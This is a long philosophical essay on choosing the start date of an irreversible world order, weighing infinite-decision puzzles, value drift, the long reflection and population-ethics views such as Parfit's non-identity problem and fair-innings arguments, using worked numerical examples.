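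An endorsed order can have the same structure. Suppose it lasts 1,000 years whenever it begins, the status quo is worth nothing, and each year of waiting adds 0.1 units to the order's yearly worth. Starting at once yields 6,000 units and starting in year s yields 6,000 + 100s. Every start is worse than a later one, but never starting yields nothing at all, which is worse than any of them. (The status quo has to be worth nothing here. At 2 units a year, an agent that waited for ever would eventually collect more than any single start could give it.)

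Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, tell a similar story about Donald Trump in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. When he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again. Each deal is good on its own, but because he keeps accepting, he spends eternity in Hell. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which a series of ever better choices leads towards a final outcome far worse than the series would suggest. Similarly, the total value rises without limit as the start is delayed, but waiting for ever is worth zero.

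According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Trump's mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later ones he will accept. The agent could try to avoid this mistake by predicting its own behaviour. If it will start at some later date, it does better to wait than to start now, so it should start now only if it would otherwise never start. But if it would never start after this year, it will face the same situation next year and ought to start then. So the agent cannot both predict its behaviour accurately and choose well every year.

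Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* describes a genie who will grant a person any level of well-being she asks for, with no maximum. Some philosophers, including Roy Sorensen, think that whatever she asks for is irrational, because she could have asked for more. Pollock and several others find it obvious that she can reasonably ask for some very high level. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that where there is no best option, we should stop asking which choice is rational and just rank the choices. On that approach, starting in year 200 is better than starting in year 100, and both are much better than never starting. This seems right, but it doesn't settle when the agent should start.

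#### Committing to a date

An agent that can bind itself irrevocably can at least avoid the worst outcome, which is getting nothing. If it commits to year 500, for example, it gets 56,000 units, although it would have got more by choosing year 501.

A plan that the agent can revise is much less useful. Arntzenius and colleagues show this with a case in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants to eat as much as she can, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She plans to stop after a million. When she reaches a million, one more piece would still do no harm, so she has as much reason to take it as she had to take the first. An agent that plans to start in year 500 will be tempted in the same way to wait longer when that year comes.

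The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece would ruin Eve. If the chances are independent and the pieces never run out, she is virtually certain to take infinitely many. The agent with a start date is less vulnerable to such slips, because starting is irreversible and needs to happen only once.

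If Eve can't bind herself and her present choice doesn't affect her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. They blame the outcome on her inability to commit, not her reasoning. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that we shouldn't excuse a decision rule in this way. His objection is hard to dismiss here, since an agent who followed the rule would postpone a good world for ever and could foresee this from year 0.

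#### Settling for good enough

A second proposal is to satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough even though a better one is available. The agent might set a target of 20,000 units and start in year 140, when the total reaches it. Tucker distinguishes an agent who wants as much as possible, and settles for less only because there is no best option, from one who wants only a good enough outcome for its own sake. Tucker calls only the second attitude "satisficing".

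When year 140 arrives, an agent that still wants as much value as possible has the same reason to wait for year 141 as it had to wait for year 140. An agent that wants only 20,000 units has what it wants and can start. Satisficing in Tucker's sense would therefore solve the problem, but it is the harder attitude to defend. Critics argue that there is always some reason to choose a better option, and that nobody should ignore that reason without a competing one. Tucker thinks the main objections to satisficing fail, but also that nobody has yet given a good argument for it. Even a convinced satisficer would have to explain why the target is 20,000 units and not 30,000.

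#### Limiting how good things can get

The third proposal, which has some independent support, is to deny that value can grow without limit. The blog post *Trust in Bayes* discusses the philosopher Vann McGee's argument that anyone who puts no upper limit on value can be led into a certain loss. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, Bill Gates can take any number of bets on when a coin, tossed repeatedly, will first land tails. The first bet pays $3 if that happens on the first toss. The second pays $9 if it happens on the second toss, but costs $4 if it happens on the first. The stakes keep growing so that each bet has a positive expected value, but anyone who takes them all is certain to lose $1.

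Arntzenius and colleagues still don't want to require a limit. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no scale of value with a limit can represent them.

Even a limit would not solve the timing problem. Suppose the order's yearly worth again follows 10 − 4e^(−s/50), which never quite reaches 10, and the order still lasts 1,000 years whenever it starts. Its total worth rises with each year of waiting but never reaches 10,000, so there is still no best date. The limit does make it easier to choose a reasonable date, since an agent that starts in year 346 gives up less than 4 units out of 10,000. But if the agent can't commit itself, then in year 346 and every year after, waiting another year will still look better.

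There is a best date again if waiting another year eventually loses more value than the improvement adds. For the order that improves by 0.1 units a year without limit, the best start is year 470 if everything ends in year 1,000. If the order instead always lasts 1,000 years but the agent discounts value at 1 per cent a year, the best start is year 40. Discounting doesn't always produce a best date. If the order's worth grew by 2 per cent a year for ever, any discount rate below 2 per cent would leave the agent without one, while any rate above it would favour an immediate start.

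## If values change during the wait, whose values decide?

Waiting 112 years for a better order makes sense only if somebody still wants that order when the time comes. By then a government will have changed hands many times, and even one person's values can change within a decade. The agent would welcome some of these changes in values in advance, but others would lead it to start something it now thinks is bad.

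Value drift is a change in values that the earlier agent would not accept as a correction. Suppose a woman wants farming to cause as little suffering as possible. She reads that fish feel pain and stops buying them. Her values are the same, and she has only learned what they imply. Then a friend asks why she ignores insects. She realises it's because she finds them ugly, and agrees that this is a poor reason. This change in her values is a correction, because she accepts it once she has heard the argument. Later she takes a well-paid job at a meat company, and after five years among her new colleagues she no longer minds how the animals live. This is value drift, because the change would have appalled her earlier self.

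Some changes in values are hard to classify as correction or drift. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon Church, which practised polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A Mormon in 1850 would probably have accepted a change prompted by revelation as a correction, but not one prompted by government pressure. To tell correction from drift, we therefore need to know what changed people's minds as well as what they ended up believing.

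### What the agent gains by learning

In another invented example, the agent has two candidate orders and is 60 per cent confident that the first is right. The right order is worth 10 units a year and the wrong one 4. The status quo is again worth 2, and everything ends in year 1,000. If the agent starts the first order now, it expects 7.6 units a year, or 7,600 in total. If it waits 20 years and learns which order is right, it gets 9,840, the same total as in the earlier example when the order worked.

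The agent can expect to gain 2,240 units by waiting, but it can't expect its confidence in the first order to rise or fall on average. That confidence is now 60 per cent, and it has a 60 per cent chance of rising to 100 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of falling to zero, which averages to 60 per cent. If the agent expected the evidence to raise its confidence to 70 per cent on average, it would already have a reason to be 70 per cent confident. The expected gain is option value, because the agent can still choose the second order if its confidence in the first falls to zero.

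Imperfect evidence can be worth waiting for if it is reliable enough. If 20 years of research will give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, an agent that waits and follows it can expect 8,664 units. If the research is right only 60 per cent of the time, no result would justify switching, and waiting loses 112 units.

Drift can have a predictable direction. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. Someone about to move abroad can therefore predict how her values will change without having any reason to change them today. An agent that can predict how its values will change should ask whether it has a good reason to change them now. If it can't find one, it is probably predicting drift.

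### How much drift is too much?

Suppose drift during the 20-year wait would lead the agent to start the wrong order. Each percentage point of risk then lowers the value of waiting by about 59 units, more than the 40 units the agent gets from the status quo over the whole 20 years. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of drift exceeds about 38 per cent.

| Case | Start now | Wait, with no drift | Highest tolerable chance of drift |
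|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7,600 | 9,840 | 38% |
| The agent is 90% confident | 9,400 | 9,840 | 7% |
| The wrong order is worth 1 a year | 6,400 | 9,840 | 39% |
| Drift leads to an order worth −10 a year | 7,600 | 9,840 | 11% |

A confident agent has little to learn by waiting, so even a small risk that its values will drift is a reason to start now. If the wrong order were worse, this would barely change the choice, because the agent might also choose that order by starting today.

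In the last case, new technology gives later people an option that nobody has now, and they would choose it only if their values had drifted. New options can therefore make waiting riskier if people with different values will choose among them.

The risk of drift also builds up over time. A 38 per cent chance over 20 years is about 2.4 per cent a year. If the agent needed 200 years to learn which order was right, it could tolerate only a 17 per cent chance over that period, or about 0.09 per cent a year.

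Gradual drift in values can lead people to act too early, even when each generation would trust the next. For example, suppose a grandmother can make an irreversible decision or leave it to her daughter, who can leave it to the granddaughter. Each knows more than the one before but wants something slightly different. Everybody loses 12 points through ignorance if the grandmother decides, 9 if the daughter does and 6 if the granddaughter does. Each also loses 2 points if the person deciding is one generation away from her, or 8 if that person is two generations away, because their values differ.

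| Who decides | Grandmother loses | Daughter loses | Granddaughter loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Daughter | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Granddaughter | 14 | 8 | 6 |

The grandmother would like her daughter to decide. But the daughter would leave the decision to the granddaughter, because that lowers her loss from 9 to 8. The grandmother would then lose 14, so she decides immediately and loses 12. All three would lose less if the daughter decided, but the grandmother can't ensure that she will.

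### Would someone in 1700 have done well to wait?

If a well-meaning European in 1700 had been able to fix his preferred social order for a thousand years, he might well have kept slavery and the subjection of women. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* applies this argument to space settlers, who might have taken slavery with them a few hundred years ago, segregation sixty years ago, and might take factory farming today. Like people who designed past utopias, we may be confident and still wrong. Intelligence and effort may not protect us. In *Quotes about the long reflection*, MichaelA (2020) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill on Aristotle, who devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery.

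The usual reply is that later people always approve of the values they ended up with. A character in a dialogue in *Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky 2008) makes this reply, pointing out that even a random walk looks like progress if we measure it from where it ends. If a man takes 100 steps along a street, tossing a coin before each one to choose his direction, he typically starts 10 steps from where he finishes. He is typically 5 steps away with 25 left to take, and 1 step away just before the last. Although he had no destination, he seems to have been heading for that spot all along.

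Yudkowsky's partial answer is that we don't have to treat our own values as the end point of moral change. He is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, and can easily imagine a wiser civilisation that counts them as people. But he admits that this doesn't prove there has been any progress. To prove that, we would need to show that some process has moved moral opinion in a consistent direction, and explain how it works.

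One of his readers suggests such a process. People might have believed all along that any beings with minds and social lives like ours deserve equal treatment, and only later discovered which beings those are. Their moral standard would stay the same while they applied it more accurately. A man who defended slavery in 1700 because he believed Africans could not govern themselves was wrong about a fact, and better evidence might have persuaded him by his own standards. But if he simply thought his own people mattered more, abolition might have looked like drift to him.

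Forethought offers several explanations of past moral change that give little reason to expect more progress. Liberal values may have spread because of historical accidents, such as which countries industrialised first or won the major wars. Liberal values may also suit industrial economies, or countries may have adopted them to make trade easier and war less likely. Even where moral progress was real, it often depended on mistreated people campaigning for themselves, which chickens and people who don't exist yet cannot do.

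Values can also get worse. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, new technology and organisation create new evils as well as ending old ones, and the trans-Atlantic slave trade was one of the new evils. Fixing the social order in 1400 might have prevented that trade, while waiting until 1700 might have made it permanent. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, is a more recent example.

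History therefore gives us a good reason to doubt our present best guess, but only a weak reason to expect later people to make a better one. If people in year 20 picked one of the two orders at random, waiting would be worth 6,900 units, less than starting now.

### How far short could a good future fall?

The errors of 1700 did terrible harm, but a mistake that looks harmless could also waste most of the future's potential. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but he expects a surviving future to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing the risk of catastrophe would gain 2 per cent of the value of the best future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as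 much. The figures are his rough judgements, so the ratio only illustrates the argument.

One of the essays in the series, written with Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, freely and at peace, and animals hardly suffer. This future could be further from ideal than it sounds, because its people might own conscious digital beings as property, or stay around one star when they could have filled a galaxy. They might also devote themselves to pleasure when friendship and knowledge matter too, or make the opposite mistake.

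MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a single flaw could remove most of a future's value, because the factors that make a future good may multiply rather than add. For example, a hypothetical future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.82, but the product of its scores is 0.1.

Many people will find this hard to believe, and the essay acknowledges that it isn't intuitively obvious. If it is right, a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) also recognises the opposite intuition, that no future could be so good that a 0.1 per cent chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

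MacAskill concludes that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. The invented example supports him if the agent knows that little. If the agent had ten equally likely candidates instead of two, starting one now would yield an expected 4,600 units, and waiting would be better unless the chance of drift was above 89 per cent. This result still assumes that the agent would learn the truth if its values didn't drift.

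### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposal to spend a very long time working out what is valuable before making any irreversible choice about humanity's future. In a 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill suggests first reducing extinction risk to almost zero. Perhaps 10 billion people could then spend 10,000 years on the question before settling other stars or committing to one kind of civilisation. Because civilisation might last for billions of years, he compares this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

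Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), is less drastic. He guesses that a period of centuries or more would be worthwhile and compares it to the Renaissance, because ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue. People would need to be confident about the broad shape of what they were aiming for before each irreversible step, but they could act without a complete answer. They could keep options open by delaying the most dangerous choices or requiring a large supermajority for them.

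Reflecting for 10,000 years would take up a tiny fraction of a billion-year future, but it would give values a long time to drift. If the two-order example lasted a billion years, the agent could tolerate a 40 per cent chance of drift over the whole reflection, or about 1 in 20,000 a year if drift is equally likely each year and nobody can undo it. Few human institutions, if any, seem to have values that stable.

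Faster reflection would reduce this risk. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI systems might eventually do more of this thinking in a few years than people could in a thousand. A reader replies that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world, and that this applies to morality too. Even if each step is 99 per cent reliable, a chain of 100 independent steps has only a 37 per cent chance of being right throughout. The reader would prefer people to reflect while they expand, but this doesn't help with irreversible actions.

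Making the world safe enough for the reflection may also require first settling some of the questions the reflection is meant to consider. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives the example of nuclear war. Removing that danger might require a world government, which could itself be irreversible. The pause would also be hard to maintain. A group that expected a large reward for reaching other stars first might leave early, and others would be more tempted to leave if they thought that group would. Preventing this might take an authoritarian state, and about 500 generations would have to accept the restrictions for the sake of people they would never meet.

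In reply to a similar worry, MichaelA says that people would only have to avoid steps that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. Humanity would also need ways to stop reckless groups just to survive until the reflection began, so by then it would probably have some idea how to do this. That makes the reflection more likely to last once it started, but it doesn't remove the worry about what people would have to settle beforehand.

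#### Would later people use the time well?

Even in a safe world with plenty of time, people might not find the right values or act on them. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that the long reflection seems to treat a lack of time to think as the main problem. It argues that people are too flawed to handle extremely powerful technologies, and that correcting those flaws would take a long time and might fail.

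More reflection might also increase disagreement. Forethought compares people's moral views to walkers who set out from the same place in slightly different directions and are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Two people could both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best. They might never agree if there is no objective answer and their judgements depend on where they started. If there is an objective answer, it might seem so strange that they would refuse to follow it.

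People might not want to know what they would value after reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that, after years of moral reflection, you would give the money to strangers instead. Forethought doubts that most people would act on that suspicion. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a similar point about a dictator who might learn what is valuable and not care, or avoid learning it to keep his existing preferences.

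The writer Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks that people who mainly want to prevent suffering should be especially wary of relying on later deciders. In his view, if careful and compassionate people end up in control, most of the bad futures will already have been avoided. He worries more about futures in which such people never get control, because keeping the decision open does little good there. He still sees some value in waiting, since later people will know more about the world, but not enough to settle the question.

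Disagreement would matter less if later people didn't have to choose a single order. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while another fills the other reachable galaxies with as much wellbeing as possible. Both could get almost everything they wanted. But any group powerful enough to take everything would have to choose to trade instead, and the compromise helps less if an agent can start only one order.

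### Choosing for more than one self

Pettigrew suggests a way to choose between present and future values without first showing that either set is right. In Open for Debate, he describes how he deliberated for a long time about whether to adopt a child. He might prefer to stay childless now but come to value parenthood above almost everything else if he adopted. We usually choose according to what we value, but that leaves open whether he should use the values he has when he decides or the ones he will have when he lives with the result.

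Pettigrew answers by treating a person as a collective of selves with different values. The present self makes decisions for all of them until the next one takes over, so it has to take its successors' values into account, though it may give its own a bit more weight. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. Pettigrew doesn't say exactly how much weight each self should get. He thinks someone who doesn't currently want a child can rationally adopt one or decide against it.

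An agent choosing a world order could do the same. Suppose it now values the first order at 10 units a year and the second at 4, but in 20 years will value them at 5 and 9. The first order has the higher weighted score only if the agent's present values get more than 40 per cent of the weight. If it counts the present generation and two later ones equally, its present values get only a third, so the second order scores higher. Over a thousand years, equal weights would give the present generation's values almost no weight.

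This also assumes that the agent knows what people will value later, but that may depend on which order it starts. Many new parents are glad they had children, and many people who remain childless may be equally glad they had none. Similarly, people may come to prefer whichever order they grow up under. A government could raise any order's score by teaching children to admire it, but that doesn't seem like a good reason to start that order. The agent can't use Pettigrew's weights to exclude this kind of approval unless it already has a way to tell a correction from drift.

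## Whose survival counts when a delay changes who sees the start?

Even if people's values never changed and the order were no better in year 20 than today, a delay would change who lives to see it start. By Bostrom's figures, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year wait, roughly 15 per cent of the number alive now.

Another invented example shows how those deaths affect the calculation. The start is safe, and the order cures the diseases of old age, so people die at 80 under the status quo and at 160 under the order. A year is again worth 2 units under the status quo and 10 under the order, but each person now receives that value separately. The order lasts 1,000 years whenever it begins. The population stays the same size because a child is born each time someone dies.

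Vera is 70. If the order starts now, she lives in it for 90 years and gets 900 units. If it starts in year 20, she dies in year 10 with 20 units, and a boy called Noah takes her place. He spends 10 years in the status quo and 150 in the order, which gives him 1,520 units.

On the impersonal view, only the total for Vera and everyone who later takes her place matters. Starting the order in year 20 instead of now raises that total from 10,000 units to 10,040, a gain of 0.4 per cent, while Vera loses 98 per cent of what she could have had. The deaths don't affect this gain of 40 units, or the loss of 160 units that the delay causes if the end date is fixed.

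This depends on other people living equally good lives in place of the dead. If the world had room for Noah whether or not Vera survived, her death would be a loss on the impersonal view too, because no one else's life would replace the years she missed.

### Is one long life better than two short ones?

Some people think replacing Vera makes things worse even if the total stays the same. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) compared a future in which Tom lives to 80 with one in which Tom and Dick each live to 40. Both futures contain 80 years of life, but Parfit thought the single long life was better and expected most people to agree.

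One explanation is that living 40 more years is better for Tom than dying at 40, whereas living 40 years is not better for Dick than never existing. Parfit rejected this because Dick's years are just as good for him as Tom's extra years are for Tom. He suggested instead that the same total benefit is better when fewer people share it equally, so that each gets more.

That would favour an early start here. Seven people occupy Vera's place if the order starts now, averaging about 1,430 units each, compared with eight averaging 1,255 if it starts in year 20. But Parfit set aside cases in which some people do much better than others, and Vera's 20 units are far below Noah's 1,520.

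Survival can't be all that matters, either. Parfit also imagined that everyone could live for a thousand years, but only by having no children, so human history would end with them. He thought this would probably be very much worse than having descendants, even if it were worse for nobody.

Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, argues both sides. One speaker says that enabling someone to exist doesn't benefit that person. The other asks the reader to imagine that someone made sacrifices a thousand years ago to save the reader's ancestors. Most people would be glad of it, and Noah could be glad of the delay for the same reason. But his gladness doesn't make up for what Vera lost, since she gets none of his years.

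### Most later people owe their existence to the date

Noah can't complain that the order started too late for him, because he would not exist if it had started earlier. As Parfit argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), a person would never have existed if his parents had not conceived him within a month of when they did. A child conceived later would have grown from a different egg and sperm.

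Large policies affect whom people marry and when they have children. Parfit thought that after one or two centuries, a community might contain nobody who would also have been born under a different policy. He asked how many of us would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. A new world order would disrupt daily life far more than most policies, so nearly everyone conceived more than a few months after an early start would probably not exist under a late one.

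This creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem. The choice of date may lead to worse lives without making anyone worse off, as long as those lives are still worth living. In his example, Clare's child will die at 40 if she conceives now. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, but conceiving now isn't worse for the first child, because that child would otherwise never exist.

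If Clare should wait, an agent choosing a date also has to consider how well later people will live, whoever they are. Parfit believed that a bad effect matters just as much when the choice that causes it also changes who exists. Others hold a two-tier view, on which such effects matter, but less than making particular people worse off.

*Infinite utility* (2021) develops Parfit's position by treating people born at the same time in different futures as counterparts. We could then compare the child born on 1 March in year 30 after an early start with the child born that day after a late start, even though they are different people. This works well if one child is born at the start of each period, as the paper assumes. It is harder to apply in Vera's case, because the next child in her place is born in year 10 under one start date and in year 90 under the other.

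A delay can still harm the people it creates if their lives are worse than nothing. Suppose the status quo is worth −2 units a year, and a girl born in year 1 dies in year 15. Her life is worth −28 units, and she would not have lived it if the order had started at once. Many people would count her bad life against the delay but give no weight to Noah's good life. Karnofsky's utilitarian speaker objects that, on this view, every birth carries some risk of a bad life and no possible benefit, so it would be best if nobody else were ever born.

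### What different views imply about the date

Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* defines person-affecting views as those that permit us to create people with good lives but, other things being equal, don't require it. It distinguishes two kinds using a choice between creating Amy, whose life would be barely good (1 unit), and Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (100 units). Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require us to create Bobby. Bostrom's standard, which counts only people alive when the choice is made, is more restrictive, though the option it favors may change as the population does.

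The example also includes Iris and Leo. Iris is 30 and survives the wait. She gets 1,300 units if the order starts now and 1,140 if it starts in year 20. Leo is born only if the order starts now. In that case, he is born in year 90, when Vera dies at 160. He spends his whole life in the order and gets 1,600 units. The table shows the gain or loss from a 20-year delay.

| Group | Total view | Narrow view | Wide view | Only people alive now |
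|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die during the wait (Vera) | −880 | −880 | −880 | −880 |
| Survive the wait (Iris) | −160 | −160 | −160 | −160 |
| Born only if the start is early (Leo) | −1,600 | Not counted | 80 better off than Noah | Not counted |
| Born only if the start is late (Noah) | +1,520 | Not counted | 80 worse off than Leo | Not counted |
| Better date | Late, by 40 per place; early, by 160, if the end is fixed | Early | Early | Early |

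The total view also includes everyone born after Leo and Noah, so its result differs from the sum of the rows. On the other views, the loss to living people determines the result. If 1.2 billion of the 8 billion people alive now were like Vera and the rest were like Iris, the 8 billion would lose an average of 268 units each from the delay. The people like Vera would bear about half of the total loss, although they are only 15 per cent of the population.

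The narrow view can count people whom the view limited to living people leaves out. Suppose the agent secretly chooses between starting in year 20 and starting in year 40, and nothing changes until year 20. Children born before then will exist whichever date it picks, so their interests count on the narrow view, even though they aren't alive when the agent chooses.

Parfit also called his preferred principle "wide", but in a different sense. He thought that coming into existence with a good life benefits a person, so all of Noah's 1,520 units would count. His verdict would be closer to the total view's, apart from his preference for giving more to each person.

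#### Problems for each view

Narrow views face problems when there are more than two options. One of Parfit's cases involves three possible people and three outcomes. Each outcome contains two of the people, one living to 60 and the other to 80.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| C | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

If each comparison counts only people who exist in both outcomes, A is worse than B because of Tom, B is worse than C because of Harry, and C is worse than A because of Dick. An agent that compared three start dates this way could find each date worse than one of the others. Parfit concluded that A, B and C are equally good.

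Thornley adds a third option to the choice between Amy and Bobby, which is to create both, each with 10 units of welfare. If creating Amy alone at 1 is still permissible, we may reject an option that is better for her and whose only other effect is to add a good life. If creating both is permissible, we may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. If we must create Bobby alone, then adding an option that we shouldn't choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

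To test wide views, Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy, and pulling the second prevents Bobby from existing. Each pull seems permissible on its own, since nobody has to create either of them. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, wide views forbid us to pull them. Thornley thinks it shouldn't matter whether we pull two levers or one. An agent that fixed its start date in stages could face the same problem.

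He concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create people with good lives. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) shows how demanding this can be with a case in which the Earth will be painlessly vaporised next year unless everyone alive accepts suffering slightly worse than a painless death. If they do, humanity will continue for a thousand generations. The principle that more good lives are better implies that they should accept, but someone who is neutral about creating happy people could refuse.

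The agent may be able to choose a date here without settling this dispute. Waiting gains at most 40 units per place on the total view, but loses an average of 268 units per living person on the other views. An agent that takes all these views seriously therefore has a reason to start early, though the balance could change if waiting did more for later people.

### Is missing the start as bad as an early death?

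Suppose the order will start in year 20, and someone poisons Vera today. She loses ten years of the status quo, worth 20 units. The delay deprived her of 880 units, 44 times as much, but most people would think worse of the poisoner than of the agent that chose the later date.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to compare a death with. Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that, on the most widely accepted account, death harms someone to the extent that her life would have gone better if she had not died then. His example is a young woman who is killed when she steps in front of a bus. If we imagine that she survived the crash, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later, so her death would seem to harm her very little. We usually want to compare her death with the long life she would have had without the crash.

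Similarly, if Vera had not died of a heart attack in year 10, another illness might have killed her in year 11. The heart attack would then have deprived her of only 2 units. But an agent choosing a date compares whole futures, and in one of them she lives to 160, so 880 is the right figure for that choice, even if it exaggerates how bad the heart attack was.

Her extra years may still be worth less to her than the sum suggests. Bostrom points out that most people would value ten more years more if they would otherwise live for 30 years than if they would otherwise live for 1,390. Thomas discusses Jeff McMahan's theory that a person's present stake in her future depends on the strength of her psychological connections to it. At 160, Vera might share few memories or aims with the woman she is now. But even if each year counted 1 per cent less than the one before, she would lose about 576 units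 from the delay.

It also matters whether the agent harms her or merely fails to help. Parfit allowed that avoiding harm may matter more than giving benefits, but thought the difference was only one of degree. If nobody else can start the order, an agent that waits is like a person who doesn't pay for a stranger's operation. If others are ready to start it and the agent stops them, the agent is more like someone who turns back an ambulance.

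An agent could think waiting is slightly better overall and still believe it ought to start now. Parfit describes a choice involving Jack, who is about to die at 70. We can give him one more year, or ensure that the next person born is Jane, who will live to 80, instead of Sally, who will live to 60. Parfit thought the outcome with Jane was better, and that this couldn't change just because Jack was now dying. But he found it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack anyway, much as parents may save their own child instead of several strangers.

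### Should the old and sick come first, or the young?

If an early start is safe and the order doesn't improve with waiting, everyone alive gains from starting early, so giving some of them extra weight doesn't change the date. The weights can matter if waiting benefits only some people. If a later order were worth 12 units a year instead of 10, Iris would now gain 60 units from the delay, while Vera would still lose 880. With 6.8 billion people like Iris and 1.2 billion like Vera, an early start is still better for the living as a whole unless each unit counts at least 2.6 times as much for Iris as for Vera.

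Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier start, because the old, sick and poor tend to have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them would die before a later start. Vera has only 10 years left without the order, while Iris has 50.

But Iris has also had 40 fewer years of life than Vera. Bostrom doubts that this gives her a stronger claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they are treated. There is only one dose of the treatment, which would let whoever gets it live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

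He finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. Vera and Iris would both die at 80 without the order, so neither would get priority. He suggests that in rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest total lives, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer. That would give older people some extra weight. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die.

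#### Has Vera had her fair innings?

The main argument for favouring the young comes from medical ethics. The philosopher John Harris, quoted in *Fair innings*, argues that everyone should have an equal chance to reach a certain age, and that any life after that is a bonus that society may withdraw to help others reach it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* gives his threshold as 70. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling behind the argument as a sense that someone who dies before a normal age has been cheated, while someone who lives past it is on borrowed time.

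*The badness of death and priorities in health* compares saving a thousand 30-year-olds with saving a thousand 70-year-olds, all of whom would live to 86 if saved. Most people would choose the 30-year-olds, partly because each would gain 56 years instead of 16. For the start date, the same reason favors the older person, Vera, because she loses far more than Iris by waiting.

The fair-innings argument doesn't help Iris much either, since she will live well past 70 whichever date is chosen. As *Healthcare Priorities* notes, the egalitarian case for putting the young first doesn't obviously apply if they will reach old age anyway. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues that people's age at death matters, rather than their current age. Someone like an 8-year-old boy who will die of cancer in year 2 would have the strongest claim. He gets 1,520 units if the order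 starts now and 4 if it starts in year 20, so the argument favours an early start even more strongly for him than for Vera.

Some people reject the fair-innings argument because it treats people unequally by age. *Systemising triage* found it in only a few guidelines for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Australian and New Zealand intensive care doctors used it to choose between patients with similar clinical priority, but Spain's health ministry rejected it as a violation of equal human dignity. Defenders of the argument can reply that everyone who is now old was once young, so everyone gets priority at some point. That is a reasonable defence of a lasting hospital policy, but it doesn't work for an order that starts only once, because there was no order for Vera to enter when she was 30.

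The threshold is also hard to set when the order changes how long people live. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* argues that life expectancy at birth does not adequately measure a normal span. If 160 becomes the normal span, Vera has had less than half of it. Bostrom similarly suggests that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer too.

A defender could say instead that a life is complete at about 70, however long other people live. Bostrom compares such a life to a full cup. He thinks the idea seems attractive mainly because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and pain, which the order might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers make it hard for others to claim that these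 patients have lived long enough, though they don't prove that a ninetieth year is worth as much as a tenth.

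## How does a risk of failure change the best date?

Vera and Iris both gain from an early start only because the start is safe. If starting the order might kill everyone, a delay that made it safer could be in their interest. It could also protect everyone who might live after them. Bostrom wrote about the larger loss of those future lives in 2003, more than two decades before his paper on superintelligence.

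He first estimated how many lives a delay would lose. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, for about a century each, every second's delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion lives.

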